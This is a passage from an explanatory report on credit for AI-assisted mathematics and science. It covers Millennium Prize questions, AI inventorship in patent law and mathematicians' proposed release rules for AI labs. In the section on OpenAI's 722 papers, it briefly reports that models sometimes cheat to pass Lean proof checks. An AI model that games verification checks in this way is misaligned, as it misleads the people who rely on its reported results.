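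Perelman's proof is a precedent for Alpöge's. Other people had to explain it because it was too short, and they have to explain Alpöge's because it is too long. The institute offered the whole prize to Perelman and nothing to the people who explained his proof. Two of them, Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu, had at first presented their paper as the complete proof. After protests they retitled it to credit Perelman and Richard Hamilton, the American mathematician whose method Perelman had completed.

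Perelman turned the money down. He told the Russian news agency Interfax that he considered the mathematical community's decisions unjust and that Hamilton had contributed no less than he had. The institute used the money to fund a position for young mathematicians in Paris.

OpenAI declined the Millennium Prize for the Navier–Stokes proof before the prize was offered. "We do not intend to claim the Millennium Prize for this result," it wrote when it published the proof. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company said its goal was to report on the progress of its AI.

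The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* argued that a company that had plainly solved the problem would claim the prize. On this reading, the refusal showed that OpenAI itself doubted its result met the formal criteria, because its fluid has an outside force acting on it. This inference is weak, since the two statements that OpenAI proved explicitly allow such a force. OpenAI also had other reasons to refuse. The prize was worth less than the computing cost, and an award would have led a committee to examine how far the proof relied on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa when OpenAI was already defending itself over credit.

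The institute could still honour the proof despite the refusal, because it takes no submissions for the Millennium Prizes and acts on its own initiative. It is less clear whether it could pay Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa alone, because the rules refer to including earlier authors "in the award", which implies that the solver receives one too. The institute would probably have to change the rules, which it has the power to do.

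Perelman turned down a million dollars, and the reasons he gave concerned how mathematicians share credit. The money OpenAI gave up was less than it had spent on the proof, and the company kept all the publicity.

### The 2024 Nobel Prizes

In 2024, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded two Nobel Prizes for AI-related work, both to people who had built a method. Half the chemistry prize went to David Baker of the University of Washington, who uses computers to design new proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the other half for AlphaFold. The physics prize went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work that made modern machine learning possible. Hopfield's 1982 network stores patterns as states of low energy, so it can recover a whole pattern from a damaged one. Hinton used ideas from statistical physics to build a network that learns patterns from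 examples.

The academy did not have to ask whether a machine had made a discovery, because it gave the prize for building AlphaFold, which has predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins. By the same logic, mathematicians would honour the people who built Claude, not the person who used it on the Riemann hypothesis. The analogy is imperfect, because Hassabis and Jumper built AlphaFold to solve one scientific problem, while the builders of a general-purpose model may know nothing about number theory.

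The Nobel statutes allow at most three people to share a prize. They let each awarding body decide whether an institution can win. The Norwegian committee often gives the peace prize to organizations, but the science prizes have only gone to individuals.

AlphaFold's main paper, published in 2021, has 34 authors, 19 of whom are listed as equal contributors. Hassabis and Jumper were among the 19, and the other 17 received no share of the Nobel Prize. There is a case for choosing the two, since Jumper led the project and Hassabis ran the company that backed it, but the team itself credited a much larger group. Their colleagues can cite the paper on a job application, but outsiders recognize the title "Nobel laureate."

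Committees seem to prefer to credit one or two people for a discovery, even when the rules don't limit a prize to three. The Breakthrough Prizes, which pay $3 million each, can go to whole teams. In 2025 the one for fundamental physics went to more than 13,000 researchers on four experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. But the 2023 prize for AlphaFold also went to Hassabis and Jumper alone.

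Choosing prizewinners is harder when a paper's byline names only a company. The AlphaFold paper listed 34 authors, so the academy at least had names to choose from. The title page of the Navier–Stokes proof lists only "OpenAI", so a committee that wanted to honour the proof would have to ask the company whom to reward.

### The Fields Medals

The Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics, rewards a person's work as a whole. According to NPR's *In a first, Chinese woman wins the prestigious Fields Medal* (2026), two to four mathematicians under 40 receive one every four years.

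The 2026 Fields Medals went to Hong Wang, Yu Deng, John Pardon and Jacob Tsimerman. Howlett (2026), in *Four young mathematicians awarded the 2026 Fields Medals*, reports that their work ranges from the theory of knots to the motion of fluids. People did all of this work. The International Mathematical Union presented the medals on 23 July, less than seven weeks before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, so the committee chose the winners before the hardest questions about AI arose.

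The next Fields Medals are due in 2030, when most candidates will have worked with AI for years. The medal honours existing work and "the promise of future achievement", according to Plus Maths' *The Fields Medals 2026* (2026). A theorem that someone proved unaided is good evidence of that promise, but one that a model proved after some guidance is much weaker evidence, because anyone with the next model may do as well. The committee will face the same problem as a hiring committee and will probably need the same remedies, such as asking candidates to explain their work in person.

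### Should a prize reward human understanding?

The case for delaying the Riemann prize is that the problem was meant to lead to new mathematics. Terence Tao said in a March interview, which Williams quotes, that mathematicians value problems like this partly because they are "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created" to solve them. The Clay Mathematics Institute similarly describes the problems as challenges that push people to develop new structures and methods. The argument is especially strong for the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true, so the answer alone told them almost nothing new. Nearly all the value lies in the reasons it is true, which so far are buried in 17 million lines of code.

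However, if human understanding is what deserves the money, then the people who produce that understanding deserve a share, which the institute may not want to accept. The present rules allow the institute to reward the solvers and people who contributed earlier insights, but not people who explain a proof afterwards. Alpöge's award would therefore depend on years of work by other mathematicians, who would get nothing from the prize fund.

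The opposing argument is that withholding the prize would misstate who solved the problem. Many people will learn the history of the Millennium Prize Problems from the list of winners, and if the entry for Riemann stays blank, they may conclude that the problem is open or that the proof failed. An institute that refused an award over attribution would also imply that nobody could work out who did what, although Alpöge has said openly how he and Claude divided the work.

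This argument is good when applied to the record but weaker when applied to the money. A prize citation can describe what Alpöge, Claude and earlier mathematicians each contributed even if not all of them are paid, and the rules already provide for a citation that recognizes unpaid work. The citation would need to be specific. A sentence crediting Alpöge with the choice of ideas and the setting, and Claude with the chain of lifts, would tell readers more than "Levent Alpöge, with Claude".

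Together, the two arguments support delaying the prize but not refusing it permanently. Waiting a few years does Alpöge little harm, since nobody disputes that he and Claude were first with a checked proof, and it gives others time to find the ideas in it. Once they have found them, a blank entry would be hard to defend. If his account is right, he chose which ideas to combine, and mathematicians have long rewarded that kind of work. Someone who had only asked the question would have a weaker case.

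### What $1 million can still motivate

The prize is now too small to motivate an AI lab to find proofs. OpenAI put its agents to work on all six Millennium Prize Problems then open. Solving every one would have won $6 million, but the whole effort would have cost about $15 million at the company's public prices. The prospect of winning played little part. "We didn't expect it to solve any", the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer. Inflation has also cut the prize's value by nearly half since 2000.

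The sum is still large for an individual, but a university mathematician cannot borrow against a prize they may never receive. The Next Web noted that only organizations able to spend on OpenAI's scale could reproduce such a result.

Prize money could do more to encourage explanation. A young mathematician who spends two years doing for the Riemann proof what Lei and Ren did for OpenAI's takes a risk, because hiring committees mostly reward new theorems. One million dollars would pay for ten awards of $100,000 to people who shorten the proof, isolate its main ideas or teach others to use them. The Clay Mathematics Institute already gives a Dissemination Award for explaining mathematics, so these awards would fit its existing work.

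The prize list also still influences which problems get attention. The institute's first aim in 2000 was to show the public that mathematics has important unsolved problems, and it succeeded so well that OpenAI set its agents to work on the whole list when a rumour of solutions spread in September. A lab that wants publicity will work on problems the public has heard of. If the institute drew up a new list, it could ask for things that a Lean file alone cannot supply, such as a proof short enough to teach in a one-year graduate course.

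## Who can patent what an AI invents?

A patent on a successful medicine can earn far more than the $1 million that OpenAI declined for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI could not have patented its proof, because patent law excludes mathematical truths. Patents do cover drugs, materials and machines, which AI systems now help to design, but nearly every country requires a patent application to name a human inventor.

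### What a patent trades

A patent is a trade between an inventor and the public. The inventor publishes a description that would let a skilled person make the invention. In return, the state lets the patent's owner stop others from making, using or selling it, usually until 20 years after the application. This temporary monopoly matters more to a company that has to fund clinical trials than the reputation it would gain for disclosure under the priority rule.

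Applicants have to name the inventor partly because ownership starts with the inventor. A company gets its right to a patent from the people who made the invention, normally through their employment contracts. If no person invented it, the company has nobody to get the right from. The requirement also stops people from patenting ideas they took from someone else, and it gives inventors public recognition even when their employer keeps the money.

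### The DABUS cases

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, began testing this requirement in 2018. He said an AI system called DABUS had devised a food container and a flashing emergency light on its own, and he filed patent applications around the world naming it as the inventor.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) treated the applications as incomplete because they identified no inventor. Thaler appealed within the office, then to a district court, and then to the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents. It ruled in 2022 that only a human being can be an inventor (Foley & Lardner, 2022). The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023 (Managing IP, *SCOTUS rejects plea to review DABUS decision*). The European Patent Office had also refused the applications, and the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Thaler in December 2023 (Managing IP, *AI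 can't invent, UK Supreme Court rules*).

South Africa granted a patent in 2021 that names DABUS, an AI system, as the inventor. Its patent office checks only the paperwork, not whether an invention deserves a patent, so the grant is weak evidence that the law allows an AI to be an inventor.

Germany's top civil court held in 2024 that an inventor must be human, but it accepted a form on which Thaler named himself and added that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention. IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) describes an English High Court ruling that Thaler could not claim to be the inventor of things he had previously said DABUS invented.

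Thaler lost twice more in March 2026. On 2 March the US Supreme Court refused to hear his case about copyright in a work made by his software, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Two days later Japan's Supreme Court dismissed the DABUS patent appeal, which made final a ruling by the Intellectual Property High Court (2025) that only inventions made by people can be patented. SOFTIC, a Japanese centre for software law, expects the legislature to decide whether that should change.

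In these cases, Thaler insisted that no person had invented anything, so the Federal Circuit did not decide when someone who uses AI as an aid can get a patent.

### The American test

US courts identify the inventor by asking who conceived the invention. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) collects the case law. Conceiving an invention means forming in the mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research or experiments, so a general goal or research plan is not enough. Building or testing the invention, which lawyers call reduction to practice, does not by itself make anyone an inventor.

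The definition comes from an 1890 treatise on patents, and the Federal Circuit applied it in a 1994 dispute over AZT, the first drug for AIDS. Scientists at Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of treating HIV with AZT and sent the compound to Hiroaki Mitsuya and Samuel Broder at the US National Institutes of Health, who showed that it worked against the virus in human cells. Makers of generic drugs later argued that Mitsuya and Broder were co-inventors. The Federal Circuit disagreed for five of the six patents, because the company's scientists already had a complete idea of the treatment and the tests only confirmed it.

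In February 2024 the USPTO had adapted a different test to people working with AI. Courts use the Pannu factors, which take their name from a 1998 case about an artificial lens for the eye, to decide who counts as a joint inventor. Each joint inventor must

1. contribute in some significant way to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention;
2. make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the full invention;
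3. do more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the art to the real inventors.

In effect, the 2024 guidance treated the AI as an unnamed partner and applied the test for joint inventors to the person. Someone who only stated a problem did not qualify, and owning the model did not help. A person might qualify by writing a prompt to draw out a particular solution or by training a model to solve that specific problem.

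The USPTO withdrew all of this on 26 November 2025, under a presidential order to review the previous administration's AI policies. It reasoned that the Pannu factors, which test for joint inventorship, still apply when several people work together but not when one person works with an AI, because an AI is not a person. The office now treats an AI system as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database, and asks only whether a person conceived the invention.

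It is hard to tell whether this makes patents easier to get. The test for a sole inventor sounds stricter, because they must have had the whole idea in mind, while a joint inventor can contribute just part of it. But the USPTO also relies on old rulings that inventors may use "the services, ideas, and aid of others", and it applies them to AI. If a chemist can adopt a model's suggestion as freely as a fact from a handbook, the test is easier to meet than before.

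### A chemist and a model

Suppose a chemist wants a molecule that blocks a protein involved in a disease.

In the first version, the chemist names the protein and asks a model for a molecule that blocks it. The model returns one structure, a laboratory makes it, and it works. The chemist had only a goal when the model produced the answer, so the 2024 test would almost certainly have ruled out a patent. The present test probably does too, though the chemist could argue otherwise. After reading the answer, the chemist has a complete idea of the molecule in mind. If a colleague had suggested it, the colleague would be the inventor, but here there is no other person. USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) also points out that the statute defines an inventor as the individual who "invented or discovered" the subject matter, and the chemist might claim to have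 discovered the molecule in the model's output.

The rule for plants counts against that argument. Under the case law the USPTO cites, someone who notices an unusual plant and propagates it cannot patent it unless they also contributed to its creation. A court could treat a molecule that someone noticed in a model's output the same way.

In the second version, the chemist draws the core of the molecule, decides which part of the protein it should bind, and asks the model to refine it. The model suggests replacing one hydrogen atom with fluorine, which makes the molecule last longer in the body. The chemist can safely claim the core structure, because the chemist thought of it before using the model. A claim limited to the fluorine version is less certain. The swap only carries out the chemist's idea if any competent chemist would have tried it, but if it was surprising, the model supplied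 the feature that makes the claim valuable.

In the third version, the model proposes 500 molecules. The chemist makes and tests 20 of them, then replaces an unstable ring in the best one. The chemist has a good case for patenting the altered molecule if the change mattered and was not routine.

One of the 500 in its original form is harder to patent. Choosing well takes judgment, and US courts accept that in unpredictable fields an inventor may not complete the conception until an experiment succeeds, which helps a chemist who ran the tests. But Mitsuya and Broder tested AZT, and for most of the patents the court did not count their testing as inventing.

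A patent cannot list an AI as an inventor, and a person who works out a whole invention does not lose the right to it by having a model check the details. Courts have yet to rule on cases between these two, and the US patent office's guidance does not bind them, according to an alert by the law firm Nixon Peabody that the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 summarized in *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026).

### Overstating the human part

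The USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, so an examiner will not normally ask to see a chemist's prompts to an AI model. Inventorship is tested years later, if the patent turns out to be valuable and a rival challenges it in court. By then the applicant has had a strong incentive to overstate the human contribution. Inventors sign a declaration that they believe they are the original inventors, and knowingly lying in it is a crime. But a chemist trying to remember which ideas came before the model's answer can exaggerate their own part without knowingly lying.

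A patent consists of numbered claims, each defining something the owner can stop others from making or doing. The law firm Nixon Peabody warns that a single claim without a human inventor might act as a "poison pill" and invalidate the whole patent, including the claims that people did conceive. The firm bases this warning on *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, a court decision about inventorship.

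Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a patent has ten claims, each with an independent 5 percent chance of lacking a human inventor. The chance that at least one lacks an inventor is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent.

If one invalid claim invalidates the rest, a patent worth $100 million when valid is worth about $60 million before anyone has tested its validity. Claims in real patents overlap, so the true risk would usually be lower, but an owner would still benefit from leaving out a doubtful claim that adds little. Atamewan (2026) argues in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* that anyone valuing an AI-assisted invention should price doubt about who invented it as a separate risk.

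AI labs have the opposite incentive, because they gain from stressing how much the model did. If a lab announced that its model had designed a customer's drug "with very little human input", the phrase Bubeck used about the Navier–Stokes proof, the customer's rivals could quote the announcement in court to challenge the patent.

### Secrecy or the public domain

When no person clearly invented something, Nixon Peabody suggests keeping it as a trade secret or having people improve it further to support a patent. Secrecy can work for a catalyst or a manufacturing step that never leaves the factory, but it works badly for a medicine because rivals can analyse the pill. When secrecy works, the public doesn't get the description that a patent would have provided, and other researchers may spend money finding the same thing again.

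The owner could also publish the finding, which would stop anyone from patenting it later. That is good for research tools that many people need, but it may mean that nobody pays for a drug candidate's trials. In the United States, the drug regulator reduces this problem by shielding new chemical medicines from generic copies for at least five years and new biological ones from close copies for 12, no matter who or what designed them.

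Whether legislatures should allow patents without a human inventor depends on what the monopoly is for. A model needs no reward for inventing, and if AI makes inventing cheap, a 20-year monopoly may be too generous a reward for each new idea, and a company with enough computing power could claim thousands of molecules. But much of the cost of a medicine comes after its invention, and the company that pays for trials needs protection whether a chemist or a model proposed the molecule. A longer period of regulatory protection would meet that need without requiring an inventor.

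### What drug developers do

Companies that design drugs with AI name their scientists as inventors and try to keep evidence of what those scientists did. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) advises these companies to document the human contribution and to organize projects so that the inventors are easy to identify. Mondaq's *USPTO Publishes New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* adds that at least one person should have conceived every feature of every claim.

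Nixon Peabody recommends that companies add questions about AI to their invention report forms and request the prompts that staff used. The prompts would be useful evidence of inventorship for a researcher who gave a model genetic data from particular cancer patients and asked for genes that met stated conditions. A researcher who asked a model to find any possible therapy in all cancer data would need to show creative selection or testing afterwards.

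In some collaborations, people have little to conceive at the start. Chai Discovery, which began in OpenAI's offices, sells drug makers its protein-design models and has no drugs of its own. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI孵化的AI制药独角兽，9个月征服6家跨国药企，捅破行业天花板* (2026) describes a trial in which the British drug maker GSK chose the target proteins and Chai's model produced the designs. GSK then made and tested the designs in its laboratories and found designs that bound to each target.

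In that trial, GSK stated the goals and checked the answers, which puts its role somewhere between the chemist's first and third versions. A patent on an unaltered design would have to be based on the selection and testing. Drug makers have usually done more by the time they file, because a molecule that binds to its target still needs work before it is fit for patients.

### Who owns the output

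The labs' contracts give the output to the customer. Under OpenAI's services agreement, a business customer owns all output, and OpenAI transfers to the customer its own rights in the output, "if any". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* contain a similar promise with the same two words. Those words matter because a contract can transfer only rights that exist. If nobody conceived a molecule, OpenAI has no patent right to transfer, and the customer owns a file describing something it may be unable to patent.

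Two customers may also receive the same answer, and OpenAI's *Business Terms* state that output may not be unique. If two drug makers ask for a molecule that blocks the same protein and get the same one, each owns its copy under its contract, but only one can patent the molecule, generally the first to file. Easy access to the answer could keep both from getting a patent, because the law denies patents on anything that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. As chemists routinely use these models, courts may come to assume that a person of ordinary skill would use them too.

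### A share of the discoveries

OpenAI has discussed earning more than a fee for the use of its models. Friar (2026), the company's finance chief, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that in drug discovery and other research, "Licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created." At Davos, Friar suggested that OpenAI could take a "license to the drug that is discovered", according to The Information's *OpenAI Plans to Take a Cut of Customers’ AI-Aided Discoveries*.

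Some readers took this to mean that OpenAI would claim part of whatever its users found. OpenAI's Kevin Weil replied that Friar was referring to interest from large organizations, and said "that's not something we're doing today". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*, Weil added that any future deal would be a bespoke agreement with a company and would not affect individual users.

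OpenAI has since introduced outcome-based pricing, which is more modest. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that some major customers can choose to pay only when the AI completes a task, such as handling a support request. That ties the price to success but gives OpenAI no stake in a discovery.

OpenAI would need a contract to get a stake in a customer's drug, since supplying the model makes nobody an inventor. A licence to a drug is worth far more if the patent is valid, and the patent is valid only if the customer's scientists conceived the drug. A lab with a stake would therefore have a reason to play down its model's part if the patent went to court, while a lab that sells access gains from playing up its model's part to customers.

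It is unclear whether labs need stakes in drugs. Drug makers have traditionally paid little for software, and owning part of a drug brought in more money. Joshua Meier, Chai's chief executive, argues that AI now adds enough value to change this. Chai signed six drug makers in nine months and reached a valuation of $3.8 billion.

A lab can also develop drugs itself and own the patents through its employees. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) says that the company is working with six drug developers and has started its own programmes, including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Its customers could then worry, as Buckmaster did, about drafting in a rival's tool. Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training on business customers' content, which protects them better than a promise of good behaviour.

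### Inventors and authors

Mitsuya was first author and Broder last author on the 1985 paper that reported AZT's effect on HIV. Those are the two most prestigious author positions in biomedicine, but the work did not make them inventors of the treatment. Journals credit people who contributed to a study and will take responsibility for it, and running the decisive experiment counts as a contribution, while a patent names only those who conceived what it claims.

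The chemist who typed one request could therefore become the author of a good paper by testing the molecule, interpreting the data, writing up the results and taking responsibility for them. That work would not necessarily make the chemist an inventor. Mistakes about credit are also harder to fix in a patent. A journal can add a missing author in a correction, and US law lets patent owners correct the list of inventors, but if no person conceived a claim, there is no inventor to add.

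A scientist who wants both a paper and a patent has to apply for the patent before publishing, because most countries refuse patents on anything already public. The paper can still put the patent at risk. *Science* asks authors who use AI to print the full prompt, and a chemist who does so gives challengers the evidence they need to argue that the model, not a person, conceived the molecule.

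## What rules have scientists proposed for labs that announce AI results?

*Science* can make authors disclose their prompts because authors want to publish there. An AI lab that announces a theorem on its own website doesn't need an editor's approval. It can brief the press before any outsider has checked the proof or asked whose ideas went into it. Most of the public credit comes within a day or two, and corrections come later and reach fewer people.

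Mathematicians usually work in the opposite order. They post a draft, colleagues look for errors and missing references, a journal's referees check the argument, and the author travels to explain it. A reputation builds up along the way. During 2026, several groups of scientists wrote rules meant to bring the labs closer to this order. The rules differ most in what a lab would lose by ignoring them.

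### The Leiden Declaration

The earliest of these rules came before the Navier–Stokes dispute. In September 2025, about 60 researchers, mostly from mathematics, computing, philosophy and history, held a conference at Leiden University. A working group of 16 then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) and published it on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

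The working group objects that companies publicize results through press releases and blog posts "on market timelines", often without a paper. It argues that the companies thereby exaggerate the machine's part and play down the earlier human work. One member, Michael Harris of Columbia University, told the news agency AFP that the labs were using mathematics to attract investment, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026).

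The group wants credit and responsibility to stay with people. Whoever publishes a machine-made proof must answer for its correctness and for the completeness of its citations, and should describe the tools and computing resources in a separate section. Since model output often omits its sources, authors also have to look for them. If they can't trace an idea satisfactorily, they should say so in the paper, which takes almost no effort and warns readers that somebody else may have a claim. The group also asks learned societies to insist that results appear in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings or books. A press release may accompany a paper but cannot replace it.

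Most of this applies to mathematicians, not companies. Alper and colleagues admit that their profession has standing in universities and public policy but no comparable role in corporate decisions. They ask only that collaborations between mathematicians and industry meet the standards mathematicians expect of each other. Otherwise they rely on mathematicians and their funders. Funders can favour projects that respect the declaration, for example, and mathematicians can refuse to use a company's tool, even if their work then takes longer.

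AI labs are unlikely to stop working on mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof without human help. A company can therefore generate vast numbers of problems and train a model on reliable feedback. That gives a lab a reason to work on theorems even without public recognition. But the training doesn't require labs to tackle famous open problems or hold press briefings.

### The Fields medallists and Timothy Gowers

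On 11 September, three days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao announced that he and 24 other Fields medallists had issued a declaration titled "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". According to Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, the medallists object to companies racing to solve the best-known open problems to show what their models can do.

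They argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and they fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

Tao's signature was notable because he had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. By 22 September, nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the declaration.

Timothy Gowers, who won the medal in 1998, was not among the 25. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agreed that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. While trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11, he took the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those. For 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, the successive rounds give 7, 19, 37 and 61, then 12, 18 and 24, then 6 every time. He worked out that repeated differences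 of *n*th powers always end in the constant *n*!, and when teachers reached the topic years later, he understood it far better for having found it himself.

Gowers, who did not sign the letter, objected to how it ranked the aims of mathematicians. He puts himself nearer to those who seek understanding because it helps them solve problems than to those who solve problems in order to understand. He thought the letter came close to telling the problem solvers that their mathematical temperament was wrong, and he worried that it could split the profession. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the 2026 medallists, did not sign either, and Gowers described his own attitude as very similar to Tsimerman's.

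Gowers disclosed that OpenAI gives him free use of its best released models, and sometimes access a few days before release, but has never paid him. His argument doesn't depend on this. If an answer has value in itself, a lab that settles an old question benefits mathematics, and asking it to stop would mean a real loss. The medallists' position makes that loss look small. But neither view makes the race attractive, since someone who lives for solving problems has the most to lose when a lab solves them first.

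### How the Advisory Group began

OpenAI responded to the medallists by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, the mathematicians instead set up an independent body and invited others to join. *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (AGMAI, 2026) introduced the group on 21 September. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, whose nine members include Gowers, the physicist Edward Witten and Martin Hairer, a medallist who had signed the declaration.

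The members are unpaid and publish their recommendations. They advise any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics, but have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, added that only the nine members take part in their conversations and that the institute provides their legal and technical support. He also wrote that they have signed nothing restricting what they say in public beyond "obvious confidentiality requirements".

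Hairer expected the labs to spin whatever the group said, and knew they could ignore it. He joined partly because refusing would have let OpenAI portray mathematicians as "out of touch luddites". He also thought that people who complain about bad practice should answer when a company asks how to do better, whether or not it asks in good faith. Jerome Buzzi, a colleague, replied under the post that the companies could easily have hired academics to bring them up to standard if they had been at all interested.

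The group's first job was to advise OpenAI on how to release solutions to more than 100 long-standing open problems. On the day the group launched, OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its internal model had resolved the problems, but it had not yet released the solutions. In the economists' account of priority, a scientist gets credit in return for disclosure. OpenAI had claimed the credit before disclosing the solutions, which left mathematicians working on old problems to wonder whether theirs were already solved.

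### What the group recommended

The group asked mathematicians what responsible release would mean and received over 600 replies. On 29 September it published its advice in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), and wrote that "a clear plurality of respondents" supported it. A plurality may be less than half, and because respondents chose to take part, the survey is not a representative poll of the profession.

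The group first asked labs to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists cannot use. The rest of its advice is for labs that continue to do so.

If a mathematician fully understands a result, they should follow the old rules by posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. When a lab releases a proof that nobody yet understands, the group wants the lab to do five things.

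1. Search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently. Have a model rewrite the proof as a normal paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements.
2. Deposit the work promptly in a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls, with a permanent identifier and a record of changes. Do not use it as marketing for a model.
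3. Publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost of computing.
4. Formalize the proof as far as possible, and state clearly which parts a computer has checked.
5. Document how the AI came to work on that problem. For a large batch, also report how the lab chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

Several of these rules directly address the disputes over credit. Under the first, a lab could not excuse a missing citation by saying that its model reached the idea by itself, since mathematicians cite whoever published an idea first even when they found it on their own. Under the fifth, OpenAI would have had to describe the rumour that led to its agents working on Navier–Stokes. For the fourth, the group wants each formal proof to include a "challenge file", which contains the theorem's statement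 without the proof. A checking program can then confirm that the proof establishes exactly that statement, and a human expert has to read only the short file.

The group also proposes that a lab that releases mathematics nobody understands should pay for people to understand it, in proportion to the importance and complexity of the results. Existing nonprofit institutions would decide who gets the money, so that the lab does not choose who explains its work.

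### OpenAI's release of 6 October

A week later OpenAI published 722 papers by its internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 sets. Most results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on the group's advice, but the release only partly follows it.

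| What the Advisory Group asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| No testing of advanced problems on closed models | Continued, and defended the practice |
| Thorough citation and readable papers | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
| A repository that no lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository, and said it was exploring community-hosted ones |
| Model name, prompts, reasoning, time and cost for each result | Ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and estimates of computing |
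| Formal proofs as far as possible | Lean code for about 45 percent of the papers, with more to come |
| The number of failed problems | Published statistics on the problems attempted |
| Money for human understanding, distributed by independent nonprofits | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

The most informative figure OpenAI disclosed was the number of problems it attempted, 4,000. It released one group of results for every 11 attempts, or one paper for every 5 or 6. OpenAI estimated that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive consumer service. If the failed attempts took as long, the whole effort took about 12,000 hours, or 17 hours for each paper and 32 for each group. Both figures are well above three hours, though still remarkably little for an open problem.

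OpenAI defended testing its internal models on mathematics and other sciences as a way to develop better tools for scientists, and said it was working to release this model responsibly. Unsolved problems are good tests because the model cannot have memorized the answers, and a lab ought to know what a model can do before releasing it. But these reasons don't justify announcing the results before release. OpenAI could have tested the model on the same 4,000 problems and published the answers on the day it gave everyone access, when others could have checked how much help the model needed.

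OpenAI's release of 722 papers left outsiders a lot to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that OpenAI has withdrawn three papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error. The post explains that Lean code written by an AI is useful evidence only after some tests, because Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness and models sometimes cheat to pass a check. By mid-November nobody had run those tests systematically on OpenAI's papers. If one expert needed a week to read each paper properly, reading all 722 would take nearly 14 years.

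According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), which several prominent mathematicians had launched in the week of the Navier–Stokes announcement, rejected the release. AHM (2026) wrote that mathematicians had not asked for the work, that releasing over 700 files at once was "a demonstration of power", and that mathematicians should stop working with OpenAI.

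AHM also accused OpenAI of drawing legitimacy from the Advisory Group while ignoring its central premise. The accusation is partly fair, because OpenAI named the group prominently without mentioning that the group had asked it not to do this kind of testing. That is close to the spin Hairer had predicted. But the group wrote its other recommendations for labs that would do the testing anyway, and OpenAI followed some of them. It published its failures, which companies seldom do.

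### The Yang–Mills review

Later in October OpenAI tried a different approach with its next major result. Yang–Mills theory, which dates to a 1954 paper by Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills, describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force (4gravitons 2026, *Yang-Mills Exists*). Physicists have used it successfully for decades without a proof that the quantum version makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. The Millennium Prize problem has two parts, which are to supply that proof and to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. On 26 October OpenAI announced that it had a proof of the first part.

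The company gave its material to a committee of five physicists before publishing it. David Gross, a Nobel laureate at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara, chairs the committee. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, co-wrote the official description of the prize problem with Witten. The material went beyond pure Yang–Mills. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes work on the full theory of the strong force and on the Standard Model, which covers all known particles.

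The committee issued four statements in about a month. In the first, it said it would check the claim carefully before distributing anything. In the second, on 3 November, it reported that it was comparing the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). It hoped to release the proof the following week and promised a full day's notice of any release.

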